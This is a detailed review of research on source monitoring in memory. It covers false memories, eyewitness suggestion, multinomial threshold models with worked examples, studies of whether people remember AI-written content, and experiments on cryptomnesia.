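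The framework explains some well-known memory errors as failures of reality monitoring. People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often later remember hearing that he broke it. They presumably imagined or inferred the breakage as they listened, then mistook their own thought for part of the sentence. The same explanation applies to people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" and later remember hearing "needle". Cryptomnesia is the reverse mistake, in which people take something they heard or read for their own idea.

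These are explanations after the fact. It is difficult to know whether a person thought of "needle" while listening to the list, and they could also say later that it was on the list only because it fits the other words so well. More direct tests change the details available to people, or how they judge those details, and measure whether their source errors change as the framework predicts.

### Similar sources and busy listeners

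*Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, by Henkel and Franklin, reports three experiments on how similarity affects reality monitoring. People saw some objects and imagined others. They were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, one they had seen. For example, someone who saw a magnifying glass and imagined a similarly shaped lollipop may later say she saw the lollipop. The more seen objects an imagined one resembled, the more often people made this mistake.

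This result makes more sense if people judge where a memory came from by the visual details that come to mind, because some of those details can come from the wrong memory. If the memory of the lollipop instead carried a label reading "imagined", it is hard to see why looking at a magnifying glass would change it. Similar memories could sometimes swap labels, but even then something about their content would affect which source people name.

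Divided attention should also cause source errors. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 people acting as police interviewers. The participants watched videos of five women describing the same nightclub assault, for about two minutes each. Each woman gave four details that the others mentioned only vaguely. For instance, one said she had gone to a club called Clouds, while the rest said only that they had gone to a nightclub. Half of the participants only watched. The other half also had to think of follow-up questions and write them down during the videos.

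After five minutes of number puzzles, everyone answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the details. For each answer, they then chose which of the five witnesses had supplied it, with photographs of the women to help them.

| | Only watched | Also wrote questions | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct detail | 83% | 77% | 25% |
| Chose the correct witness | 43% | 40% | 20% |

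The extra task reliably lowered memory for the details, but its effect on source accuracy was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that both would fall. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* cites research suggesting that memory for sources would fall more than memory for details.

However, the experiment does not show that distraction spares source memory. The data are compatible with anything from a small gain in source accuracy to a loss of about eight percentage points, which would be larger than the observed loss in memory for the details. Hanway and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

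They suggest that source accuracy was low in both groups because the witnesses resembled each other. All five were women of similar age and the same ethnicity who told much the same story. The framework would predict this, but every participant saw the same five women. To show that the resemblance caused the errors, the researchers would have needed another group to watch five witnesses who were easier to tell apart.

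Participants also reported whether they remembered each answer, just knew it or were guessing. When they chose the wrong detail, they rarely said they remembered it (3% of the time in the group that only watched and 7% in the other group). When they chose the wrong witness, they said they remembered her about a fifth of the time. A wrong source can evidently feel like a memory, as we would expect if people reach correct and incorrect attributions in the same way.

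### Misled witnesses

Real witnesses often hear or read about an event after seeing it. Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film and asked some of them how fast a white sports car had been going when it passed a barn. The film contained no barn, but these people were more likely than the others to say later that they had seen one. According to the framework, they may have pictured a barn when they read the question and later mistaken that image for part of the film.

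If that is right, the form of the test should matter. A witness asked "Did you see a barn?" may say yes because the barn seems familiar. If she is asked to choose where the barn came from, she has a reason to look for details that show whether it was in the film or the question. In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson compared the two kinds of test on people who had looked at a picture and read a misleading text about it. The effect of the misleading text disappeared when people chose a source instead of answering yes or no.

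Multhaup, De Leonardis and Johnson (1999), in *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, studied the effect of test format in older adults, who have more trouble remembering sources. The 128 participants each looked at a picture and wrote a description of it. Half then read an accurate description of the scene, and the other half read a misleading one. Comparing the two groups is essential because people sometimes claim to have seen things that nobody suggested to them.

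Lindsay and Johnson's result is good evidence that people can have source information that they don't use until someone asks for it. It is weaker evidence about courtroom testimony. Their participants read the misleading text straight after seeing the picture, whereas a witness may testify years after a crime, when the details that would distinguish what they saw from what they learned later have faded. Misleading information can also make the original details harder to recall, and asking about sources will not bring them back.

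Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tested whether the same approach can undo a false memory that somebody already believes, using childhood events that had never happened. *Unringing the bell* describes how the participants' parents helped to devise plausible false events, which interviewers then asked the participants about in three sessions. Some interviewers only said that the information came from the parents. Others also used strongly suggestive techniques, such as guiding people to imagine the event and urging them to try harder to remember it.

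At the end of the third interview, the researchers tried to reverse the false memories in two ways. They reminded participants that what seems like a memory may come from a photograph or a family story, a technique they called source sensitisation. They also explained that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, and can come to remember things that never happened. The share of false events that people remembered fell back to its level in the first interview, about 15% in one suggestion condition and 25% in the other. True memories changed less. A year later the rate was 5%, but by then the researchers had told participants about the deception, so the techniques alone do not explain the lower rate.

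A larger study has since found that training people to think about sources did not reduce false reports. Buecken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2026) tested this source sensitisation training on 294 people, using a variant of the same method of implanting memories. They presented the results in a poster, *Trained but Still Tricked*, in Barcelona in May 2026. False beliefs and memories increased across all participants between the second and third sessions, and the researchers suggest that such memories resist correction.

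The two results may not conflict. Oeberst and colleagues combined source sensitisation with a general explanation of false memories, and the explanation may have produced most of the effect. The setting could matter too. When an interviewer who has been encouraging a memory starts to warn that such memories can be false, a participant may stop reporting it to comply, whether or not she still believes it. Even so, the 2026 result makes it unsafe to assume that reminding people about sources will correct a false memory, although a source question can stop some errors when the misleading information is recent.

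### Can the framework be wrong?

The framework could account for either result. If sensitisation works, the explanation would be that people raised their criterion and looked harder at the details. If it fails, the explanation would be that repeated imagining made the false event detailed enough to pass even a careful check. Because the framework allows for so many kinds of detail and lets the criterion move, it may be able to explain almost any result.

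Valerie Reyna pressed this objection in an exchange over false memories. She and Charles Brainerd had developed a rival account, fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the exact form of an experience separately from its general meaning, or gist. In 1997 Reyna and Lloyd argued that many findings on false memory challenged the source monitoring framework. Lindsay and Johnson (2000), in *False memories and the source monitoring framework*, replied that Reyna and Lloyd had misunderstood it. Reyna (2000), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and source monitoring*, answered that this reply had made the problem worse. She said Lindsay and Johnson now allowed that similarity between sources could increase confusion, decrease it or make no difference, and that traces of cognitive operations might fail to distinguish what people had perceived from what they had thought. She granted that the framework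 had power and scope, but found it imprecise and impossible to falsify.

Similarity could have opposite effects. If a test word resembles one on the list, it may feel familiar and fool people, or it may remind them of the real word and so help them reject it. A theory needs to state in advance which will happen. The framework also leaves open how people combine the details. *Monitoring what is real* mentions two possibilities, adding up the details weighted by importance or comparing the whole memory with earlier ones, and these need not give the same answer. *Source Monitoring and Eyewitness Memory* (2020) describes the framework as "an evolving set of ideas", which is fair and partly explains why it is hard to refute.

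One reply is that the framework is meant to predict which confusions will be common, not each individual error. Johnson and Mitchell predict that people will make more errors when sources are alike, when they attended to something other than the source while learning, and when they judge in a hurry or by a low standard. Henkel and Franklin could have found that people confused imagined objects with seen ones no more often when the two resembled each other, and Lindsay and Johnson's comparison of the two kinds of test could also have contradicted the framework.

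This reply works only if a failed prediction counts against the framework. Hanway and colleagues predicted that the extra task would lower source accuracy, but they found no such drop. People who only watched were right 43% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so accuracy had plenty of room to fall. This weakens the possible defence that the five witnesses were too alike for attention to help much. The experiment was too small to refute the prediction, but using the witnesses' similarity to explain away the result would be exactly what Reyna complained of.

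The framework is therefore more useful for ranking the risk of different confusions than for explaining why someone made a particular mistake. To test it more strictly, researchers need to measure memory and judgement separately. Wulff points out that they cannot do this from the answers alone, because someone who names the right witness may have remembered her or guessed.

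## Separating remembered sources from guessed ones

Suppose a woman hears 20 warnings about drugs, 14 from her doctor and six from advertisements. A month later she remembers every warning but none of the sources. If she answers "my doctor" each time, she will be right 70% of the time. The share of sources that people name correctly is therefore a poor measure of how many they remember. The same problem arises when a language model guesses plausible document titles.

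With two sources, experimenters usually take the same number of items from each, so that giving the same answer every time scores only 50%. But that is still 50% without remembering any sources, and someone who favours one source will appear to remember that source well and the other badly. Expectations about who says what can also affect memory and guessing differently, so *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* recommends measuring the two separately.

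### The two-high-threshold model

In 1996 Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a model that separates remembered sources from guessed ones, building on work by Batchelder and Riefer. Researchers still often use it, as *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* notes. It applies to experiments in which people study items from two sources, A and B, and later see those items mixed with new ones. For each item, they answer "A", "B" or "new".

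The model treats memory as all or nothing. A person either detects that an item is old or has no information about it, and she either remembers its source or has to guess. She may also detect that an item is new, for instance because she would have remembered such an odd word. These two ways of detecting an item's status are the "two high thresholds" of the model's name. Slotnick, Klein and colleagues (2000), in *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory*, give the full set of parameters. A simple version needs five probabilities:

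- $D$: she detects an old item as old, or a new item as new.
- $d$: she remembers the source of an old item that she has detected.
- $a$: she guesses A for a detected item whose source she does not remember.
- $b$: she guesses "old" for an item that she has not detected.
- $g$: she guesses A for an undetected item that she has guessed to be old.

There are three ways to answer "A" to an item that came from A. She can detect the item and remember its source, detect it and guess the source, or fail to detect it and guess both that it is old and that it came from A. Adding the three probabilities gives

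$$P(\text{"A"} \mid A) = Dd + D(1-d)a + (1-D)bg.$$

She answers "B" to the same item only if she guesses the source wrongly, and "new" only if she misses the item and guesses that it is new:

$$P(\text{"B"} \mid A) = D(1-d)(1-a) + (1-D)b(1-g),$$

$$P(\text{"new"} \mid A) = (1-D)(1-b).$$

For an item from B, remembering the source leads to the answer "B", while the guessing terms stay the same:

$$P(\text{"B"} \mid B) = Dd + D(1-d)(1-a) + (1-D)b(1-g),$$

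$$P(\text{"A"} \mid B) = D(1-d)a + (1-D)bg.$$

The probability of answering "new" is the same as for an item from A. A new item has no source to remember, so she answers "A" with probability $(1-D)bg$ and "B" with probability $(1-D)b(1-g)$.

Suppose a person detects 80% of the items ($D = 0.8$) and remembers the source of 30% of the old items she detects ($d = 0.3$). She guesses "old" for 30% of the items she does not detect ($b = 0.3$), and when she guesses a source, she picks A 70% of the time ($a = g = 0.7$).

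| Item | Answers "A" | Answers "B" | Answers "new" | Right source, among old items called old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 67.4% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 78% |
| From B | 43.4% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 50% |
| New | 4.2% | 1.8% | 94.0% | |

She remembers A and B equally well, but she seems to remember A much better because she favours it when guessing. Averaging the two scores gives 64%, the same as if she guessed A and B equally often. The average therefore removes the effect of favouring A, but it still includes her lucky guesses.

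The average also depends on item memory. If she detected only 40% of the items, and nothing else changed, the average would fall to 60%, because a larger share of her "old" responses would be guesses. Her source memory, as measured by $d$, would be no worse. Cooper and colleagues used models of this kind to separate the effects of age on source memory from its effects on item memory.

Researchers see only the answers, so they have to work backwards. In this example, she answers "new" to 94% of the new items and 14% of the old ones, and the difference gives $D = 0.8$. She answers "A" to 67.4% of the items from A and 43.4% of those from B. Guessing contributes equally to both figures, so the difference of 24 percentage points is $Dd$, and dividing by 0.8 gives $d = 0.3$. Her answers to the new items also show how she guesses, since she calls 6% of them old and attributes 70% of those to A.

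This works because the example assumes that people detect items from A, items from B and new items equally well, and remember both sources equally well. Without those assumptions, the model has eight unknown probabilities. *Source memory for advertisements* explains that an experiment with two sources provides only six independent proportions for estimating them, two for each kind of item. Researchers must set some of the probabilities equal, then check whether the restricted model fits the answers. A good fit does not prove that the restrictions are true, because different restrictions may fit equally well.

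### What would a doctor say?

People who have forgotten an item's source may guess it from the item's content. Bayen and colleagues studied this in 2000 with statements that suited either a doctor or a lawyer. *Hierarchical Multinomial Modeling of Individual Differences in Memory* (Arnold, 2014) includes a later experiment by Arnold, Bayen and two colleagues that used German versions of these statements.

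Forty-eight people saw 96 statements, each with the face and name of one of two men, Ralf and Uwe. A third of the statements suited a doctor, a third suited a lawyer and the rest suited both equally. Each man made half of the statements of each kind, so a statement's content gave no clue to who had made it. Half of the participants learned the men's professions before studying the statements, for example that Ralf was a doctor and Uwe a lawyer. The others didn't learn them until just before the test.

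The next table covers the statements that suited one profession. Its first two result columns show how often participants named the right man for the old statements they called old. The researchers assumed that people guess sources the same way whether or not they have detected the item, so $g$ here is the probability of guessing the man whose profession suits the statement.

| Learned the professions | Right when the speaker suited the statement | Right when he did not | $D$ | $d$ | $b$ | $g$ |
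|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 71% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Just before the test | 82% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The people who learned the professions late had much worse source memory, yet they did better when the speaker suited the statement. They guessed the doctor for medical statements and the lawyer for legal ones, so they were right when the speaker suited the statement and wrong when he did not. They did not know the professions while studying the statements, so their expectations must have influenced them at the test. For statements that suited both men equally, neither group's guesses reliably favoured one man.

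The values of $D$ are low because the test was hard. Each new statement was one that participants had studied, with a word or phrase changed. This is also a problem for the model, which treats any source a participant names for a new statement as a guess. A participant who mistakes an altered statement for the original may remember who said the original.

People who knew the professions from the start may have guessed less one-sidedly because they could notice, for example, that Ralf, a doctor, made as many legal statements as medical ones. Spaniol and Bayen had proposed in 2002 that people match their guesses to how often they think each source made that kind of statement, and fall back on stereotypes only when they have no idea. In both of Arnold's groups, participants who thought the men had mostly made statements suited to their professions also guessed that way more often, with correlations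 of 0.45 and 0.55.

However, participants estimated these frequencies after the test. Someone who has just credited most of the medical statements to the doctor may infer from those answers that he did make most of them. The correlations would then arise at least partly because guesses shape beliefs about frequency. Among people who learned the professions late, those with worse source memory guessed more one-sidedly (a correlation of −0.62), as the matching account predicts. But with 24 people in each group, all these correlations are imprecise.

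*Source memory for advertisements* found the same kind of guessing when the expectation was about honesty. In its first experiment, 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands. Half the claims were believable (for example, that some glucose tablets had done well in a comparative test), and half were not (for example, that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible). The researchers labelled half of each kind as advertisements and credited the rest to an independent product-testing foundation.

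After about ten minutes of another task, the students recognized around 80% of the claims. They remembered the source of 2% to 37% of these, depending on the source and how believable the claim was. When they did not remember, they guessed "advertisement" more often for unbelievable claims, although just as many of those came from the foundation. When the students first read the believable claims, they rated those labeled as the foundation's 0.7 points more credible than those labeled as advertisements, on a scale from −3 to 3. By the test, the labels made a difference of less than 0.3 points.

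### Is source memory all or nothing?

The threshold model treats memory for a source as all or nothing, so a person who faintly recalls a deep voice either remembers that a man spoke or knows nothing about the speaker. In signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, every item produces some evidence about its source, ranging from strongly favouring source A to strongly favouring source B. Items from A and items from B produce overlapping bell curves of evidence. The person answers "A" when the evidence for A passes a criterion she has set, and she sets it lower if she favours A.

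Both accounts can explain the 64% average in the worked example. On the threshold account, she remembers the source of 28% of the old items she calls old and guesses the rest. On the graded account, she has weak evidence about the source of all these items and remembers none of the sources in the threshold account's all-or-nothing sense. The centres of the two bell curves are then about 0.7 standard deviations apart.

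The accounts make different predictions when she changes her criterion. Suppose she becomes so reluctant to answer "A" that she does so for only 7% of the items from B that she calls old. The threshold account predicts that she will still answer "A" for 35% of the items from A that she calls old, because she remembers the source of 28% and guesses A for another 7%. The graded account, with bell curves of equal width, predicts only about 22%, because a strict criterion also rules out many items from A whose evidence is weak. Researchers plot the rate of correct "A" answers against the rate of incorrect ones at many criteria. This plot, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), should be a straight line under the threshold account and a curve under the graded account.

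A single test can provide all the points on this plot if people rate their confidence, because counting only very confident answers is like setting a strict criterion. In Slotnick and colleagues' first experiment, 24 students heard 80 words, half in a man's voice and half in a woman's. They then rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that a man had spoken each word, that a woman had, and that the word was new. The source plots were curved in this experiment and in two others, which favours the view that evidence about source is graded.

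But Klauer and Kellen showed in 2010 that a threshold model, which treats memory as all-or-nothing, can also account for curved plots if people do not always give the highest rating when they remember a source. The students had reason not to, because the researchers had told them not to use only 1s and 7s.

A straight line is also ambiguous. Yonelinas found nearly straight source plots in 1999, but when Slotnick and Dodson reanalysed the data in 2005, they found curves for the words that people recognised most confidently. The original plots were straighter because they included words that people barely recognised and whose source they could only guess.

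Other kinds of data avoid some of these problems. If remembering a source is all or nothing, and people are very sure only when they remember, they should never be very sure of the wrong source. *Spatial Memory Activity Distributions Indicate the Hippocampus Operates in a Continuous Manner* found that people made such errors at a rate reliably above zero when deciding between left and right. This counts against a strict threshold model, though a looser version could allow for overconfident guesses. Neither account fitted the ROC curve from the same answers well.

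Harlow and Donaldson (2013) found evidence for a threshold in source memory, below which people retrieve nothing and guess. Participants studied words paired with points on a circle, then tried to mark the right point for each word, so their errors could be of any size. Some answers clustered around the correct point, while others seemed to fall anywhere on the circle, as guesses would. A model that mixed the two kinds of answer fitted better than one in which all answers came from a single distribution around the correct point. Memories above the threshold could still vary in precision, so the threshold is compatible with some graded evidence.

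When measuring source memory, using either account instead of the raw score may matter more than which account is used. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* reports five experiments in which researchers changed people's tendency to favour one answer. Both kinds of model captured this as a change in bias, and the paper describes them as at least equally valid measuring tools. But a claim that someone remembers 30% of the sources is literally true only if source memory is all or nothing.

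### Did an AI write it?

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, used a threshold model to study whether readers spontaneously register whether an AI or a person wrote what they are reading. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine using six websites to research for a pub quiz. Three sites offered content written by AI, as chatbots do, and three by people, as online encyclopedias do. Participants read descriptions of the sites and then saw 84 trivia statements in mock screenshots of them. Nobody told them that they would later be tested on the sources.

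On the test, participants saw the same statements and 42 new ones, and for each they chose a website or "new". Someone who has forgotten which site a statement came from may still remember that an AI wrote it, and will then choose among the three AI sites, so any wrong answer will be another AI site. But someone could also pick the wrong AI site by chance. Metzger and colleagues therefore used an extended model, which Klauer and Wegener introduced in 1998, with separate probabilities for remembering the exact source and for remembering only its category.

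Participants recognized 79% of the statements but remembered almost nothing about their sources. Among the statements they recognized, they remembered the exact website for 1% of those from AI sites and 5% of those from human sites. When they had forgotten the website, they remembered whether it was an AI or human site for an estimated 0% of the AI statements and 12% of the human ones. These estimates imply that, among the statements they said they had seen before, they chose the correct type of site for 51% of the AI statements and 56% of the human ones, mostly by guessing.

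Metzger and colleagues conclude that people either do not pay attention to whether an AI or a person wrote something, or do not think it important enough. They also acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources altogether, which would explain why they remembered so few of the websites. The experiment therefore cannot show that readers are especially inattentive to AI authorship. The estimate of zero has a standard error of six percentage points, so readers may have remembered the category for a few of the AI statements. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with more noticeable sources.

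People might remember more about an AI's contribution if they had worked with it themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later they saw the sentences again and said whether they had used the chatbot for each idea and for each sentence.

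Participants named the right source for 66% of the ideas, but a threshold model estimated that they remembered the source for only 39% of the ideas they recognised. They named the right source for 73% of the sentences and remembered it for an estimated 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they did not remember the source, they guessed that they had used the chatbot for 43% of the ideas and 60% of the sentences.

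Accuracy varied widely around these averages. When the idea came from the chatbot, participants identified its source correctly 79% of the time if they had also used the chatbot for the sentence, but only 38% of the time if they had written the sentence themselves. Forgetting alone cannot explain the 38%, because if they had forgotten the source of all these ideas and guessed "chatbot" 43% of the time, they would have been correct for about 43% of them.

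Participants probably inferred where the idea came from by looking at the sentence, the only part of their work shown in the test. Over half said that features such as tone, grammar or length helped them decide. The model uses a single guessing rate for all ideas, so it cannot represent this inference. Zindulka and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce some patterns in the answers, and they treat its estimates as rough averages. The sentence was a poor clue in their experiment because participants had alternated between using the chatbot and writing alone from one sentence to the next, regardless of where the idea came from. Outside the laboratory, people who write up an idea have often thought of it themselves, so the same inference would be right more often.

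## Cryptomnesia: taking an earlier idea for a new one

In the chatbot experiment, people often said they had thought of ideas that the chatbot had supplied. When the idea comes from another person, psychologists call this error cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review by Gingerich and Sullivan, describes it as claiming another person's idea without remembering having encountered it. More exactly, the person must have encountered the idea before, later reproduce it from memory, and sincerely believe that it is new or their own.

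The term "cryptomnesia" is older than the experiments. *Cryptomnesia and Parapsychology* (1983) applies it to people who seemed to receive information by paranormal means but had read or heard it before and forgotten. Even there, the term applies only if we can assume the person is honest.

Suppose a man tells his neighbour that cartons of grapefruit juice should carry a warning for people who take statins, and six months later she suggests this to her pharmacist. If she remembers the conversation but presents the idea as her own, she is copying him deliberately. If she wasn't listening when he spoke and later thought of the warning herself, the likeness is a coincidence. If she says she heard the idea somewhere but can't remember where, she has source amnesia. It is cryptomnesia only if the idea came from the conversation and she believes that she thought of it. The pharmacist would hear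 the same suggestion in every case except source amnesia, where she admits that the idea is not hers.

### George Harrison and Helen Keller

The best-known case is George Harrison's number-one hit "My Sweet Lord". The psychologist Adam Grant tells the story in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Southern Methodist University excerpted. Harrison had written new words, but the melody and harmony matched "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. In the lawsuit that followed, the judge ruled that Harrison had copied the song subconsciously. Harrison later wrote that he had not been consciously aware of the similarity and wondered why he hadn't realized.

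Harrison was a professional musician when "He's So Fine" was a hit, so he had almost certainly heard it. Coincidence is possible, since popular songs draw on a small stock of notes and chords, but the match was close. His sincerity is the hardest condition to check, because he had good reason to deny copying the song deliberately. Rainsford notes in *Source monitoring in musical tasks* (2018) that copyright law makes no exception for unconscious plagiarism, so the verdict did not depend on whether he was sincere.

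Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote a story called "The Frost King" in 1891, when she was 11. After it appeared in print, readers noticed that it shared its plot and some of its wording with Margaret Canby's "The Frost Fairies". Keller did not remember the earlier story, and her teacher did not know it. But a friend of theirs had owned Canby's book and had probably spelled the story into Keller's hand about three years before.

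Keller's exposure to the earlier story is only probable, but coincidence is hard to believe. Her sincerity is more plausible than Harrison's, because she was a child who had written the story as a birthday present. She may also have had unusually few cues for telling a story she had heard from one she had made up, because other people's stories reached her as words spelled into her hand, without voices or printed pages.

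Neither case proves cryptomnesia. Plagiarism Today's *Plagiarism Taboo Topics* points out that the error is easy to fake, and that someone who reproduces a long passage word for word has very probably copied it on purpose. An experimenter can identify cryptomnesia more reliably than a court, because she can record who said what and when.

### Brown and Murphy's three tasks

In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, of SMU, published the first experiments on cryptomnesia. People in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each person had named four of each. In the next task, called recall-own, everyone tried to write down the 16 items they had named themselves. In the last task, generate-new, they tried to add to each category four items that nobody had mentioned.

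Writers usually summarise the results by saying that people took others' ideas for their own in 3% to 9% of cases, as in Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The 3% figure probably comes from the initial turn-taking, when people sometimes repeated an item that someone had already named. Hot Air's *The accidental plagiarist in all of us* (2016) gives a range of 7% to 9% of answers for the two later tasks.

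Grant reports the same errors as the share of participants who made at least one, which sounds much worse. That share was 75% in the recall-own task, where participants claimed someone else's item as their own, and 71% in the generate-new task, where they offered someone else's item as new. If a person gives 16 answers and each has an 8% chance of being someone else's, the chance of at least one such answer is $1 - 0.92^{16}$, or about 74%.

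Some of these matches would occur even if nobody remembered anything, because most people asked to think of a sport will name football or tennis. Brown and Murphy therefore compared their rates with chance. Elliman (2009) reports in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* that people took others' items more often than chance in all three tasks, and most often in the generate-new task (9%).

The chance level depends on the task. In recall-own, people who have forgotten their own answers may make up likely ones, some of which happen to match a partner's. Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, estimated how often this would happen in a related experiment. Pairs of people took turns forming letters and shapes with their bodies, and a day later tried to repeat either their own movements or their partner's. The researchers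 counted how often participants had formed each shape in each way, then used a computer to draw random answers from those frequencies and estimate how many would match the wrong person's movements by luck.

The difficulty with the generate-new task is that a repeated answer may not meet the definition of cryptomnesia. Someone who had never met the group might easily name several of the same sports. A member of the group names fewer of them because she recognises most of the used ones and rejects them. When she does write "tennis", she has failed to recognise it as used, but she may not have got it from the group. She may have forgotten that anyone said it and then thought of it independently. The experiment still counts this as plagiarism.

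People most often repeated the items of whoever had spoken just before them, which suggests that they had been preparing their own answer instead of listening. Grant argues against inattention because only 8% of participants offered one of their own earlier items as new. But people can hardly avoid attending to what they say themselves, so inattention to others would produce this difference. Participants also had three times as many items from other people to repeat. If they had had that many of their own, each with the same risk of being repeated, about 22% would have repeated one, which is still far below the 71% who repeated someone else's.

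Brown and Murphy required a full set of answers in the recall-own task. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, object that people who ran out of memories still had to write something, and may have knowingly put down a partner's item, which would not be a sincere error. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, did not require a fixed number of answers. Their participants were less confident about plagiarised answers than about correct ones, but still rated themselves highly certain of a large proportion of the plagiarised ones, so at least some of the errors are sincere.

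### Harder tasks and longer delays

Naming animals is easy, and people rarely care who named which one. Marsh and Bower (1993), in *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, used word-search puzzles instead. People took turns with a computer to find words in four puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. This may be because people still have to pick a word out from the letters around it, so finding it a second time can feel like discovering it. Plagiarism rates also depended on the delay before the test and on how thoroughly people had processed the words.

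In 1991, Brown and Halliday studied the effect of a one-week delay. Hollins and colleagues later did so with categories like Brown and Murphy's, in a version of the task that also recorded the opposite error. Nineteen people worked in pairs, each naming eight items in each of eight categories. They came back after a day and again after a week. Each time, they recalled as many items as they could from half of the categories and wrote each one in a column for their own answers or a column for their partner's.

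| Error | After one day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's items that people recalled as their own | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| Own items that people recalled as their partner's | 6.3% | 17.2% |

These percentages are shares of the items people recalled, so forgetting items altogether does not by itself explain the increase. To find the cause, the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked 81 people to recall items from one person only and to write down everything else that came to mind in a separate column. Items from the wrong person made up a slightly smaller share of what came to mind after a week than after a day. The errors rose because people had become worse at rejecting those items.

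### Old ideas that seem new and other people's that seem one's own

In the generate-new task, people err by treating an old idea as new, which is a failure of item memory. In the recall-own task, a person may remember that the idea came up last week but be wrong about who suggested it, which is a source misattribution. The 2013 review's definition, which specifies "no recollection" of earlier exposure, fits the first error better than the second.

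The difference matters because the same experience can affect one error and not the other. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, observed that people in real disputes have usually thought about an idea, and often developed it, after first hearing it. In their experiment, groups came up with unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants then thought of improvements to a quarter of the ideas, imagined and rated another quarter, heard another quarter again, and did nothing further with the rest.

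A week later, improving and imagining had helped people equally to recall their own ideas, and both had made them less likely to offer an old idea as new. But people who had improved someone else's idea were much more likely to recall it as their own, while imagining it did not have this effect.

In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) repeated this in two experiments, in which 27 and 29 students completed both sessions. The first experiment used objects such as bricks and paper clips. In the second, students suggested ways to improve the university, the city centre and student life. Students improved some ideas to suit themselves and others to suit someone over 65.

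| | Left alone | Imagined | Improved for oneself | Improved for an older person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of recalled ideas that were someone else's** | | | | |
| Uses for objects | 15.6% | 15.6% | 36.6% | 36.2% |
| University and city | 26.8% | 21.7% | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| **Old ideas offered as new, per person** | | | | |
| Uses for objects | 1.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| University and city | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

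The percentages are high partly because people recalled few ideas of any kind. In the experiment with objects, students claimed as their own an average of 0.3 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had left alone, and 1.4 of the 12 that they had improved. A large relative increase can also come from a low starting point. In a 2008 experiment by the same researchers, improving ideas twice multiplied the number of plagiarised ideas by as much as 13.

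Perfect and Stark explain the effect through the source monitoring framework. Thinking of an improvement takes the same kind of mental effort as thinking of an idea, and people use traces of that effort to decide which ideas were theirs. Imagining a brick as a doorstop leaves a mental image, which is easy to distinguish from the effort of coming up with an idea. Improving an idea and imagining it both make it more memorable, which helps people recognise it as old when they are trying to produce something new.

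Perfect and Stark tried to rule out three other explanations for why people claim ideas they have improved, namely that improved ideas contain more detail, seem better, or suit the person who improved them. In an earlier study, people who imagined ideas that somebody else had improved did not claim them more often than other ideas, so extra detail alone was not enough. In another, the researchers gave people invented ratings from a panel of judges. The number of improvements a person made affected how many ideas they later claimed, but the ratings did not. The comparison in the table counts against personal relevance, since adapting an idea for a pensioner had the same effect as adapting it for oneself.

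### Ideas from experts

The quality of an idea, or of its source, affects how often people mistake it for a new idea of their own. Bink, Marsh and two colleagues (1999) gave people suggestions for reducing traffic accidents and attributed them to either town planners or students. Elliman reports that people later offered 13% of the planners' ideas as their own new ideas, compared with 8% of the students'. The researchers had switched the labels between participants, so the suggestions attributed to planners were no better than those attributed to students.

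Perfect, Field and Jones (2009) tested both influences at once. Each participant took turns producing ideas about health and the environment with a partner who claimed to be an expert in one of the two. The partner worked for the experimenters and gave the same ideas whichever expertise they claimed. Claimed expertise increased the number of the partner's ideas that people offered as new, but not the number they recalled as their own. Improving the ideas increased the number recalled as their own but not the number offered as new, which makes this a double dissociation between the two errors.

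It is less clear why credibility matters. Bink and colleagues suggested that people spontaneously think more about what experts say. When they asked participants to come up with an implication of every idea, participants plagiarised the students' ideas as often as the planners'. But this explanation seems to conflict with the work of Stark and Perfect, in which thinking more about an idea never made people more likely to offer it as new, and sometimes made them less likely to. Perfect and Stark proposed that people trying to be original discard ideas that seem familiar or poor, but keep good ideas that they have not worked on. This explains Perfect and Stark's results with the invented ratings, but not why thinking of an implication would increase plagiarism of the students' ideas.

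### Similar partners, distraction and direct questions

The framework predicts more confusion when two sources are alike or when people are distracted. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting of recall all affected cryptomnesia. For example, people mistook more of a partner's ideas for their own when the partner was of the same sex, and when they recalled the ideas alone rather than with the partner present.

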